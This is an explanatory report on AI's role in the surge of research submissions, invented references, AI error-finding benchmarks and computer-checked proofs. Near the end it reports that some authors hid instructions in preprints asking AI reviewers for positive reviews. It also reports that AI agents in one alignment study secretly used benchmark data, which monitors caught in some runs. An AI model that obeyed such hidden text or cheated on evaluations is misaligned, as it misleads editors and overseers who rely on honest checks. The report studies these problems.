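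By these figures, submissions had moderately outpaced reviewers before 2026, and journals closed much of the gap by desk-rejecting papers. The 33% jump in early 2026 is harder to absorb this way, especially for small journals with part-time editors. The counts also don't measure how long reviewers spend on each paper, so they wouldn't show if reviewers handled as many papers as before but read them less carefully.

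Part of the shortage is that editors fail to find the people who are willing to review. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* (2026) reports that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, or about 18 days for each review they secure. Editors had the most success with reviewers they already had a relationship with, but relied most on the methods that worked worst. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accepted more often than those in the United States and western Europe. Open Forum's *How peer review lost the plot* reports that some Australian editors sent 30 or more invitations to get two reviewers, and that 55% of the 139 editors surveyed called finding reviewers a significant or very significant challenge.

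Journals were finding it harder to get papers reviewed before AI-generated papers appeared. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of review invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

The scientific literature was growing long before ChatGPT. Achim cites estimates that it grew 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Nee and colleagues cite a rise from 1.92 million articles in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, or about 6.6% a year. Growth in submissions at that rate would account for about a third of Elsevier's 20% rise in 2025.

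AI is an obvious candidate for the rest, but other things also changed, and their effects are hard to separate. Nee and colleagues tried to separate them for mathematics by building a "synthetic" mathematics archive, a weighted mixture of 18 other arXiv archives whose combined growth had closely matched that of mathematics from 2018 to 2025. From January to August 2026, the real archive listed 47,127 papers, 33.5% more than a year earlier, while the synthetic one predicted 42,113. Mathematics was therefore 11.9% above the prediction, after gaps of no more than 2% in each of the previous four years. Other reasonable choices of archives and starting dates gave gaps of 9.6% to 14.9%.

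This figure measures how much faster mathematics grew than other fields. The researchers stress that it isn't the share of growth that AI caused. Physicists and computer scientists use AI too, so the comparison subtracts any effect of AI that all the fields share. Extending each series' own trend from before ChatGPT avoids this problem and puts mathematics 36.8% above expectation, but the estimate rises to 62.1% if the trend starts in 2020 instead of 2018.

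The pattern of authorship is more telling. The number of people who posted at least one mathematics paper rose by 17.2%, but the number who posted ten or more in eight months rose from 107 to 289. Papers with a single author rose by 54.7%. Among authors with at least five papers, the number who had posted nothing in the same months of the previous two years rose from 90 to 267. We would expect a sudden increase in very prolific newcomers if AI had made papers much easier to write. The researchers matched authors by name, so some of these newcomers may be several people with the same name, but the 2025 counts had the same problem. These increases all came before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October.

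Estimates of AI-written text show that AI writing tools have spread widely among researchers. Liang and colleagues (2025) used word frequencies in 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 to estimate that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics. A later analysis of about 7.3 million articles from four publishers, cited by Nee and colleagues, put AI-influenced text at about 12% in 2023 and 57% in 2025. These figures include text from authors who only asked a chatbot to correct their grammar, so they don't measure how many papers would not exist without AI.

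### More papers per author and a reversed signal

A more direct approach is to follow individual scientists as they start using AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities) and 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv.

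The researchers had no record of who used AI, so they inferred it from abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. If a later abstract's vocabulary was close enough to that of the rewrites, they counted the paper as AI-assisted. They treated its authors as AI users from then on, and compared the change in their output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. They left out the core AI fields, where the number of papers was rising quickly anyway.

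After adopting AI, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gains were larger for people who probably found it harder to write in English. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0% more on arXiv and almost 90% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. Some of the extra papers may be good research that would otherwise have been delayed for months while the author wrote it up in a second language.

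The study doesn't prove that AI caused these gains. Someone who writes ten papers has more chances to trigger the detector than someone who writes one, so a productive spell can look like the result of adopting AI. The increases also apply only to adopters. If a quarter of arXiv's authors had adopted AI and each wrote 36% more, the total number of papers would rise by about 9%.

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether the writing in a paper still indicated its quality. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Promotional language showed the same reversal. Referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR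 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed it too, so the result is less likely to be due to the short time the preprints had to be published.

One explanation for the reversal is that AI lets weak researchers write like strong ones. In the economic models, good writing stops being a signal of quality for the same reason, because it has become easy to produce. Anna Wexler, an assistant professor of medical ethics who edits a bioethics journal, similarly says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles look polished, but the underlying arguments fall somewhat short. Another explanation is that the detector probably misses authors who heavily edit what the AI wrote, so the most ornate papers it catches may be the ones edited least. The reversal would then reflect carelessness more than AI use as such. Either way, an editor who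 treats sophisticated prose as a good sign will now often be wrong. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would hurt many of the people AI had helped.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that do not exist. These references are a useful sign of unchecked AI output because anyone with a good database can search for the cited paper. The largest count is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

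The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. An AI model then removed items that were probably not academic works, such as news stories, and helped to correct titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search reduced that share further. Even before language models, some references could not be found because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess.

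The excess began to appear in 2023 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 it had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends to August continued for the rest of the year.

Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with some, but no more than a tenth, of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the problem therefore comes from ordinary-looking papers whose authors did not check every reference. On arXiv, these authors had 62% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, though by 2025 they were producing papers about as fast.

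An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues gives much lower numbers. Their software checked 2.5 million papers in the freely reusable part of PubMed Central. It compared each reference with the record for its identifier, then searched four databases for the suspicious ones. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented references over more than three years, according to ThePrint, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

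The two studies counted different things. Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, which is a serious omission because an invented paper may well not have one. They checked how many of the flagged references were invented (91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*) but not how many invented references they missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Zhao's estimate is a statistical excess rather than a count of confirmed inventions. It would be too high if authors had begun to cite more obscure sources after 2022 for other reasons, and too low if AI often attached the wrong authors to a real title, because the search checked only titles. The steep rise that both studies show is more certain than either total.

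Smaller counts by hand confirm that papers are citing invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* manually checked 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented. The number in the proceedings of one conference, SIGCSE TS, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had a real title and the right venue, but every author was wrong. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting.

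A paper with an invented reference can still have a correct result, and even in 2026 the *Lancet* audit found invented references in fewer than 0.4% of papers. It is more worrying that so many get through review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions passed moderation. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the *Lancet* audit had flagged remained uncorrected. A program can look up a reference in seconds, so the cause was journals' failure to make the check routine rather than a shortage of expert time.

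### How much of the saved time goes into checking

Authors are supposed to do the first check themselves. In a survey for *AI in science: Early insights*, by Achim, Mihai Codreanu, Alex Imas and colleagues (2026), 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time reported spending more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

A biologist who saved eight hours a week and spent three of them checking would still be five hours ahead. The other 54% used a quarter or less of their saved time for checking. This could mean that the output needed little checking, that they were good at it, or that they were careless. The figure also excludes scientists who saved no time with AI, some of whom may have lost all of the gain to checking. The percentages are rough because scientists estimated their own hours.

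### What arXiv, conferences and journals did

arXiv introduced four restrictions in about a year. The rule of October 2025 that computer-science survey articles must first pass peer review also covers position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Both are easy to generate with AI because they need no new data. An honest author of a good survey may now wait months for a journal's decision while the field moves on.

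arXiv then expanded its endorsement rule in late 2025 and January 2026, after a rise in unscientific submissions had overburdened its staff. First-time submitters now need an established author to vouch for them, according to The Next Web. That is easy for a doctoral student at a large university and hard for an independent researcher who knows nobody in the field. Nee and colleagues propose judging such rules by moderators' time, wrongful rejections and the results of appeals. No evaluation of that kind has appeared. arXiv's submissions still grew by 26.8% in the first eight months of 2026, though they might have grown faster without the rule.

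In 2026 arXiv also set a penalty for authors who plainly had not read what an AI wrote for them. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its computer-science section, gave examples in the announcement, such as invented references and a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers (quoted in 404 Media). Such authors face a one-year ban, and arXiv then accepts their papers only after peer review elsewhere. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the peer-review requirement applies in some cases and typically ends after three accepted papers. A section chair has to confirm each penalty, and authors can appeal.

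The ban does little harm to careful authors unless a co-author breaks the rules. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, so a physicist who did the experiment could be banned for a year because someone else let a chatbot write the bibliography. Very large collaborations can instead identify and punish the member responsible. The rule also catches only obvious traces of AI use, so it would miss an author who has an AI system invent plausible data and then removes the chatbot's remarks. Sigurðsson adds that detection tools soon go out of date because AI changes and users adapt.

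The cap on individual submissions followed in autumn 2026. The journalist Frances Jones reports that it sharpened the debate about how to protect the literature. Judging by the mathematics data, a cap would do more to stop extreme cases than to reduce the total load. The most prolific 1% of authors accounted for 6.5% of authorships in the first eight months of 2026, so a cap that halved their output would remove only about 3% of authorships. A tighter cap would reduce the load more but would also affect heads of large laboratories and mathematicians having an unusually good year.

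Some conferences had acted earlier. The computer-vision conference CVPR limited each author to 25 papers in 2025, which affects very few people. Most journals chose disclosure policies instead. A study of 5,114 journals, cited by Nee and colleagues, found that about 70% had a policy on AI, but that signs of AI writing rose at similar rates in journals with and without one. This is the clearest evidence on whether any of these measures worked, and it suggests that the policies had little effect on how much authors used AI to write their papers. The policies may still have made authors more honest about using AI, which the study's text detector could not measure.

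Silverchair found that 53% of reviewers used AI for reviewing tasks, mostly without instructions from the publisher. Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals check references automatically when a paper arrives. Their software has 91% precision, so about nine in every hundred references it flags would be flagged wrongly. An editor should therefore ask the author about a flagged reference before rejecting the paper.

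### Technology or incentives

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, argued in July 2026 that AI was making publishing worse. His editorial, *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), says that careful human checking of AI-generated papers creates bottlenecks and makes publishing slower and more expensive. The rise in desk rejections fits with editors having more work. Authors' survey answers give less support to the claim about speed. In Silverchair's survey, only 19% of authors named slow decisions as a problem, while 60% complained about having to log in to several submission systems, according to NISO.

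Dahl had argued in May that incentives were more to blame for the surge than technology. Universities reward researchers for publishing more, and insecure jobs add to the pressure, which also leaves people less time to review. AI also makes cutting corners feel innocent. A researcher who buys a paper from a commercial "paper mill" has to find and pay a seller and knows that this is cheating, while one who has a chatbot draft the manuscript can think of it as help with the writing.

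Researchers were under pressure to publish long before submissions jumped by a third, so incentives alone can't explain the timing. Nor can AI alone explain why scientists used the time it saved to write more papers instead of better ones. Dahl's explanation could be tested at universities that stopped counting papers when they hire and promote. If Dahl is right, researchers there should take up AI as readily as others but submit far fewer extra manuscripts.

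## Experiments on how well people and AI find errors

Software can look up a reference in seconds, but checking references is only a small part of reviewing a paper. If AI could also find wrong equations and unsuitable statistical tests, people would spend less time on each check and the shortage of reviewers would matter less. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can find such mistakes by giving them papers with known errors. Similar experiments on human reviewers began decades earlier, and the reviewers' results are a fairly low standard for AI to match.

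### How many errors human reviewers catch

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and recruited 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper, and training helped only slightly.

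These counts may be too low, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the rest. But in Schroter's study, reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, which suggests that many of them missed the errors.

Reviewers also disagree about which papers deserve publication. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees independently judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%). Since both rejected most papers, these disagreements meant each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

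### The origin of the 21% figure

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten AI models on 83 papers containing 91 serious errors. The papers' own authors had admitted every error, either by withdrawing the paper or by replying to a critic on the discussion site PubPeer. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors (its recall), and 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91 (its precision). People who doubt that AI can check research often cite the recall figure.

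Recall is the share of the known errors that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its complaints that are right. Suppose a tool makes 20 complaints about a paper with 10 known errors, and 6 of them each identify a different error. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision is 6/20, or 30%. A tool could reach perfect recall by objecting to every sentence, but its report would take too long to read. At o3's precision, a reader would have to read about 16 complaints to find one known error.

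Son and colleagues counted a complaint as false if it did not match one of the 91 errors, even if it identified a real, previously unnoticed mistake. They thought such cases were very unlikely, but this rule can only lower the measured precision. Results also varied widely by kind of error. When o3 had four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

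A 2026 workshop abstract, *The Verification Bottleneck: Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science* (a different work from Achim's economic model), still gives 21% as the recall of "current AI", although that figure was out of date within a year. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 29 of the errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model many times, found 26 (89.7%).

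The tool divides a paper into sections and gives more computing time to the difficult ones. Separate AI agents examine each section, and another agent combines their reports and searches the web to remove objections based on nonexistent papers or theorems. Gemini, in a single attempt, accepted a false claim in one paper, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

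Progress since 2025 has been smaller than the jump from 21% to 90% suggests. The 21% score also covers duplicated figures and other errors that Google's team left out, and the team was more lenient in deciding whether a complaint matched an error. The papers also date from 2024, so Gemini may have seen some of the retraction notices during training. The fairest older comparison is o3's 62.6% on equations and proofs. Google's team reported no precision for this test.

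Surveys of authors give some idea of how useful the tool is outside a benchmark. Google offered it to people submitting papers to two computer-science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said the tool had found an error in a theoretical result that took more than an hour to fix, as did 11.6% of 124 STOC authors. Only 64.8% of the ICML authors and 55.8% of the STOC authors said the comments were mostly or entirely factual. Authors who had found the tool useful may have been more willing to answer.

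### The best results on planted errors

Researchers can test an AI system on very recent papers by planting errors themselves. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. A panel of AI models from three companies then decided which errors each of twelve systems had found.

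| Type of error | Skepthical, on astrophysics | GPT-5.5, on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 46.7% | 57.8% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 91.1% |
| General problems, such as contradictions | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| All errors | 70.6% | 81.1% |

These were the systems with the highest overall recall in each field. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which combines several models with software for algebra and calculation. They finalised it the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they could not have tuned it to those papers. They gave GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, 978 lines of instructions.

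Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 substantial programs to check the papers' claims, compared with none under the short prompt. Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. An editor who gives a chatbot a one-line request may therefore get much weaker checks than the benchmark's best results suggest.

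False alarms were less common than in 2025. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about copies without planted errors were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. The panel judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, again GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a public plan made before a study begins). None of the systems flagged that these were missing, though without them readers can't tell whether the researchers had tried many analyses and reported only the best.

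*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), from Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, used a similar method in eight fields. Litvak reports that its best set-up found 71.6% of the errors. According to the paper, the group's own system was much better than a single request to a model at finding errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. It was hardly better at finding altered mathematical symbols. It found 47.3% of them, compared with 45.8% for the single request.

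These results look much better than the 29% in Schroter's study, but the errors were very different. A reviewer of a medical trial may notice that the researchers assigned patients unfairly but overlook a less important error, such as a wrong digit. Neither Zubeldia's team nor Litvak gave the altered papers to human reviewers. Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors match the errors researchers make, or how common each kind of error is.

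### How much human time AI checking saves

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed the ten papers for about 30 cents each. It made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and roughly seven of those 51 identified planted errors. An editor who spent three minutes on each comment would need more than two and a half hours per paper. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them.

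Benchmarks that measure only recall, the share of known problems a system finds, favour systems that make more comments. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test with 717 known problems in 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, a branch of mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, while the other models reported two to seven. The test did not penalise extra reports, so GPT-6 Astra had an advantage whether or not its additional reports were right.

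Weaker models can raise so many false alarms that an editor who trusted them would have to reject nearly every article. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three openly available models by asking whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged more than 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals.

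AI may save the most time when the author uses it to check a paper before submission. An author knows the paper well and can dismiss a mistaken comment in seconds, while a referee might need half an hour to work out why it is mistaken. The author also has a reason to fix real errors, and nobody needs to find another reviewer.

### Trials with people and AI working together

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports the largest randomised trial of AI in peer review, which tested whether AI could improve reviews written by people. ICLR, which received 11,603 submissions for 2025, used an AI system to send private feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. The system checked for problems such as vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and rude remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and it played no part in acceptance decisions.

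About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Together they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions, and their reviews became about 80 words longer on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Reviewers assigned to receive feedback also had longer discussions with authors.

The trial shows that AI can get some reviewers to explain themselves better. It did not test whether they found more errors, and a clearer review can still be wrong. The 80-word figure comes only from reviewers who chose to revise, so it overstates the effect on a typical review.

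The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, tested AI on a task closer to verification. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*, Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use it for help, and some let it do the work with as little guidance as possible. Each team tried to reproduce a published paper's results from its data and code, and looked for errors.

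Teams without AI reproduced results about as often as teams that used it for help, and had a success rate 57 percentage points higher than AI-led teams. They also found 0.7 more major errors per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams. The AI-assisted teams may have trusted the chatbot too much, or spent time on it that they would otherwise have spent reading the code.

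These teams worked in 2024, when AI systems were far weaker. By 2026, AI agents could rerun most of the published analyses in the CORE-Bench benchmark, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also reports success in social science. The large gap in reproduction has therefore probably closed for papers with complete data and code. A harder problem is that papers often omit how researchers treated missing values or which cases they excluded, and *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) identifies these undisclosed choices as a cause of failed reproductions. Brodeur's other finding, that people found fewer errors with AI help, needs retesting with current systems.

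### Papers written to fool an AI reviewer

All the error benchmarks used papers whose authors were not trying to deceive an AI system, which is becoming a less realistic assumption. An analysis by the company Pangram, cited by Jayaram and colleagues, found that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules, so some authors now have a reason to write for an AI reader. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that authors at 14 institutions had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their preprints, such as white text asking for a positive review.

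The problem was still serious a year later. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), an article in *Science News*, reports on such weaknesses. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on automated research up to June, similarly warns that AI reviews can be coherent but too lenient, or open to manipulation.

Software can remove hidden text, but an author could also exploit a checker's known weaknesses. Even Skepthical missed more than half of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, so a dishonest author could support a false claim by misreporting someone else's paper. A tool's average recall on honest papers is therefore a poor guide to how often it would catch an author who had studied it. Human reviewers are also easy to deceive, but an author can't test a paper on them repeatedly before submitting it, as they could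 with software.

### Measured success and expert judgement

Two AI safety studies from August 2026, both involving Anthropic researchers, help explain why AI can look better than experts in one kind of research and worse in another. Only one of the studies had a way to measure success.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering agreement with users, in small AI models. Public benchmarks already measured each behaviour. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

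For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, working for up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

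In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI could judge which research was worth doing. Ten safety researchers rated research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher confidently preferred one to the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models did about as well as guessing.

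Some of the models' failures had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed, by up to 25 percentage points, the probability a model assigned to one being better. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

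Fable 5 reached 60% accuracy only when it reasoned at length. At a low effort setting it scored 48%, no better than guessing. It was the only model whose accuracy rose with more reasoning both when it compared two proposals and when it rated them one at a time.

The researchers' judgments are also a weak standard. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because one researcher had a strong preference, and the models could not discuss their answers with anyone. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. TASTE therefore measures whether AI shares the experts' preferences, which could be wrong.

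Other fields show a similar divide. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts AI research problems with measurable goals. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed experiments that reached the experts' best scores with less than half the computing time. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

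These results suggest that AI will relieve referees of checking calculations well before it can tell an editor which papers matter.

### Whether detectable signals measure scientific value

Some checks that are easy to automate are hard to justify. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman distinguishes checks for basic integrity, such as whether references exist, from checks presented as measures of scientific quality, such as whether a study was preregistered. An invented reference is plainly a fault, but a missing preregistration may not be, since the study might be excellent exploratory work. A preregistered study might also test a worthless idea.

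Hullman argues that debates about reforming science have not produced a small set of detectable signals that reliably separates good research from bad. If journals require such signals, authors will spend more effort on displaying rigour and less on theory or exploration. A computer scientist might run twenty unnecessary robustness tests because the reviewing software counts them. This could happen even if the software only advised human reviewers, since authors would still want to pass its checks.

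One reply is that human review is poor too. A commenter on Hullman's article says that journals widely adopted formal peer review around 1950 without any evidence that it worked. Results from the *BMJ* experiments and the NeurIPS committees support this scepticism. It would be unreasonable to ban a tool for missing 30% of errors if the people it helped missed 70%.

The reply is more convincing about finding errors than about judging value. If journals shared a single automated standard, such as a screening tool, they could all reject the same unusual paper. Hullman asks developers to state their assumptions about each signal so that scientists can dispute them, but does not want to ban AI from reviewing.

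### When the same kind of model writes and checks

A second check is useful only if it finds errors that the first one missed. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and an AI checker catches 80% of these and approves every correct paper. It approves 84 papers, including 4 with serious errors. An equally good second checker would miss about 1 of those 4 if its weaknesses were unrelated to the first checker's, but all 4 if its weaknesses were the same.

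More wrong papers could pass if the same model also wrote the papers. It would probably have corrected the errors it could easily recognise, so those left would be unusually hard for it to find. If its recall on these errors were 40% instead of 80%, 12 wrong papers would pass. A benchmark would not reveal this problem if people or other models had planted its errors.

In Litvak's experiment, the best model found 71 of the 100 errors, but the general-purpose models together found 91, so they had some different weaknesses. Running the same model again found no new errors. All eleven systems missed the same 7 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Similar training could be the cause, but some errors may also be hard for any reader to find.

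Models may also favor their own work. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies, partly because of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. A mixed panel helps with that bias, but not with mistakes that all the models learned from the same textbooks and websites.

Checks that do not depend on a model's judgment protect better against errors. A program that recalculates an average will give the right answer even if the model that wrote the paper and the model that reviewed it both got it wrong. The protection is incomplete if a model also chooses what the program calculates.

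Chen and colleagues' experiment combined both kinds of check. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents that developed the training methods, and the same model approved their code. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including secret use of benchmark data, and the researchers excluded those runs. They could not count the cheating that the monitors missed. But the operating system also kept one benchmark's data out of the agents' reach, so a method that looked good to Claude still had to do well on a test that neither the agents nor the monitor could influence. The proposals in TASTE did not have to pass a test of this kind.

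## Computer-checked mathematics in 2026

An ordinary computer program can check each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so the check does not depend on any AI model's judgement. Few mathematicians used such programs until recently, because experts needed years to rewrite a long proof in a formal language. AI agents now do most of that work. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents took eleven days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Smaller projects no longer need a company's resources, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

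Computers can now check mathematical proofs, but mathematics still has problems that checking doesn't solve. This makes it the best field for studying what else limits knowledge.

### How Lean confirms a proof

Mathematicians use Lean more than any rival proof checker, partly because its shared library, Mathlib, already contains so much formalised mathematics.

A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even by definition. Each step applies a definition or an earlier theorem. People and AI systems can look for the steps in any way, but they have to produce a complete list. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules. If someone writes *a* + *b* = 2*mn*, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing the surrounding text is. Readers therefore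 have to trust the kernel but not whoever found the proof.

Lean also lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place. Lean tracks these gaps, so a reader can ask for a list of everything a theorem assumes. A finished proof normally uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof had no gaps, but the kernel accepted it only because of a missing check on an unusual kind of definition, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. More worryingly, the false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written by someone else in a different programming language. That version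 had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed only days earlier.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is free of contradictions. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche and describes the work in *Riemann con leche* (2026). De Moura warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that a bug in the checker's compiler could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore had AI translate the checker into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

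Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent would look for a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

### Four questions about an AI-written proof

Eight days before the Riemann hypothesis fell, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem. They appeared on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

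1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

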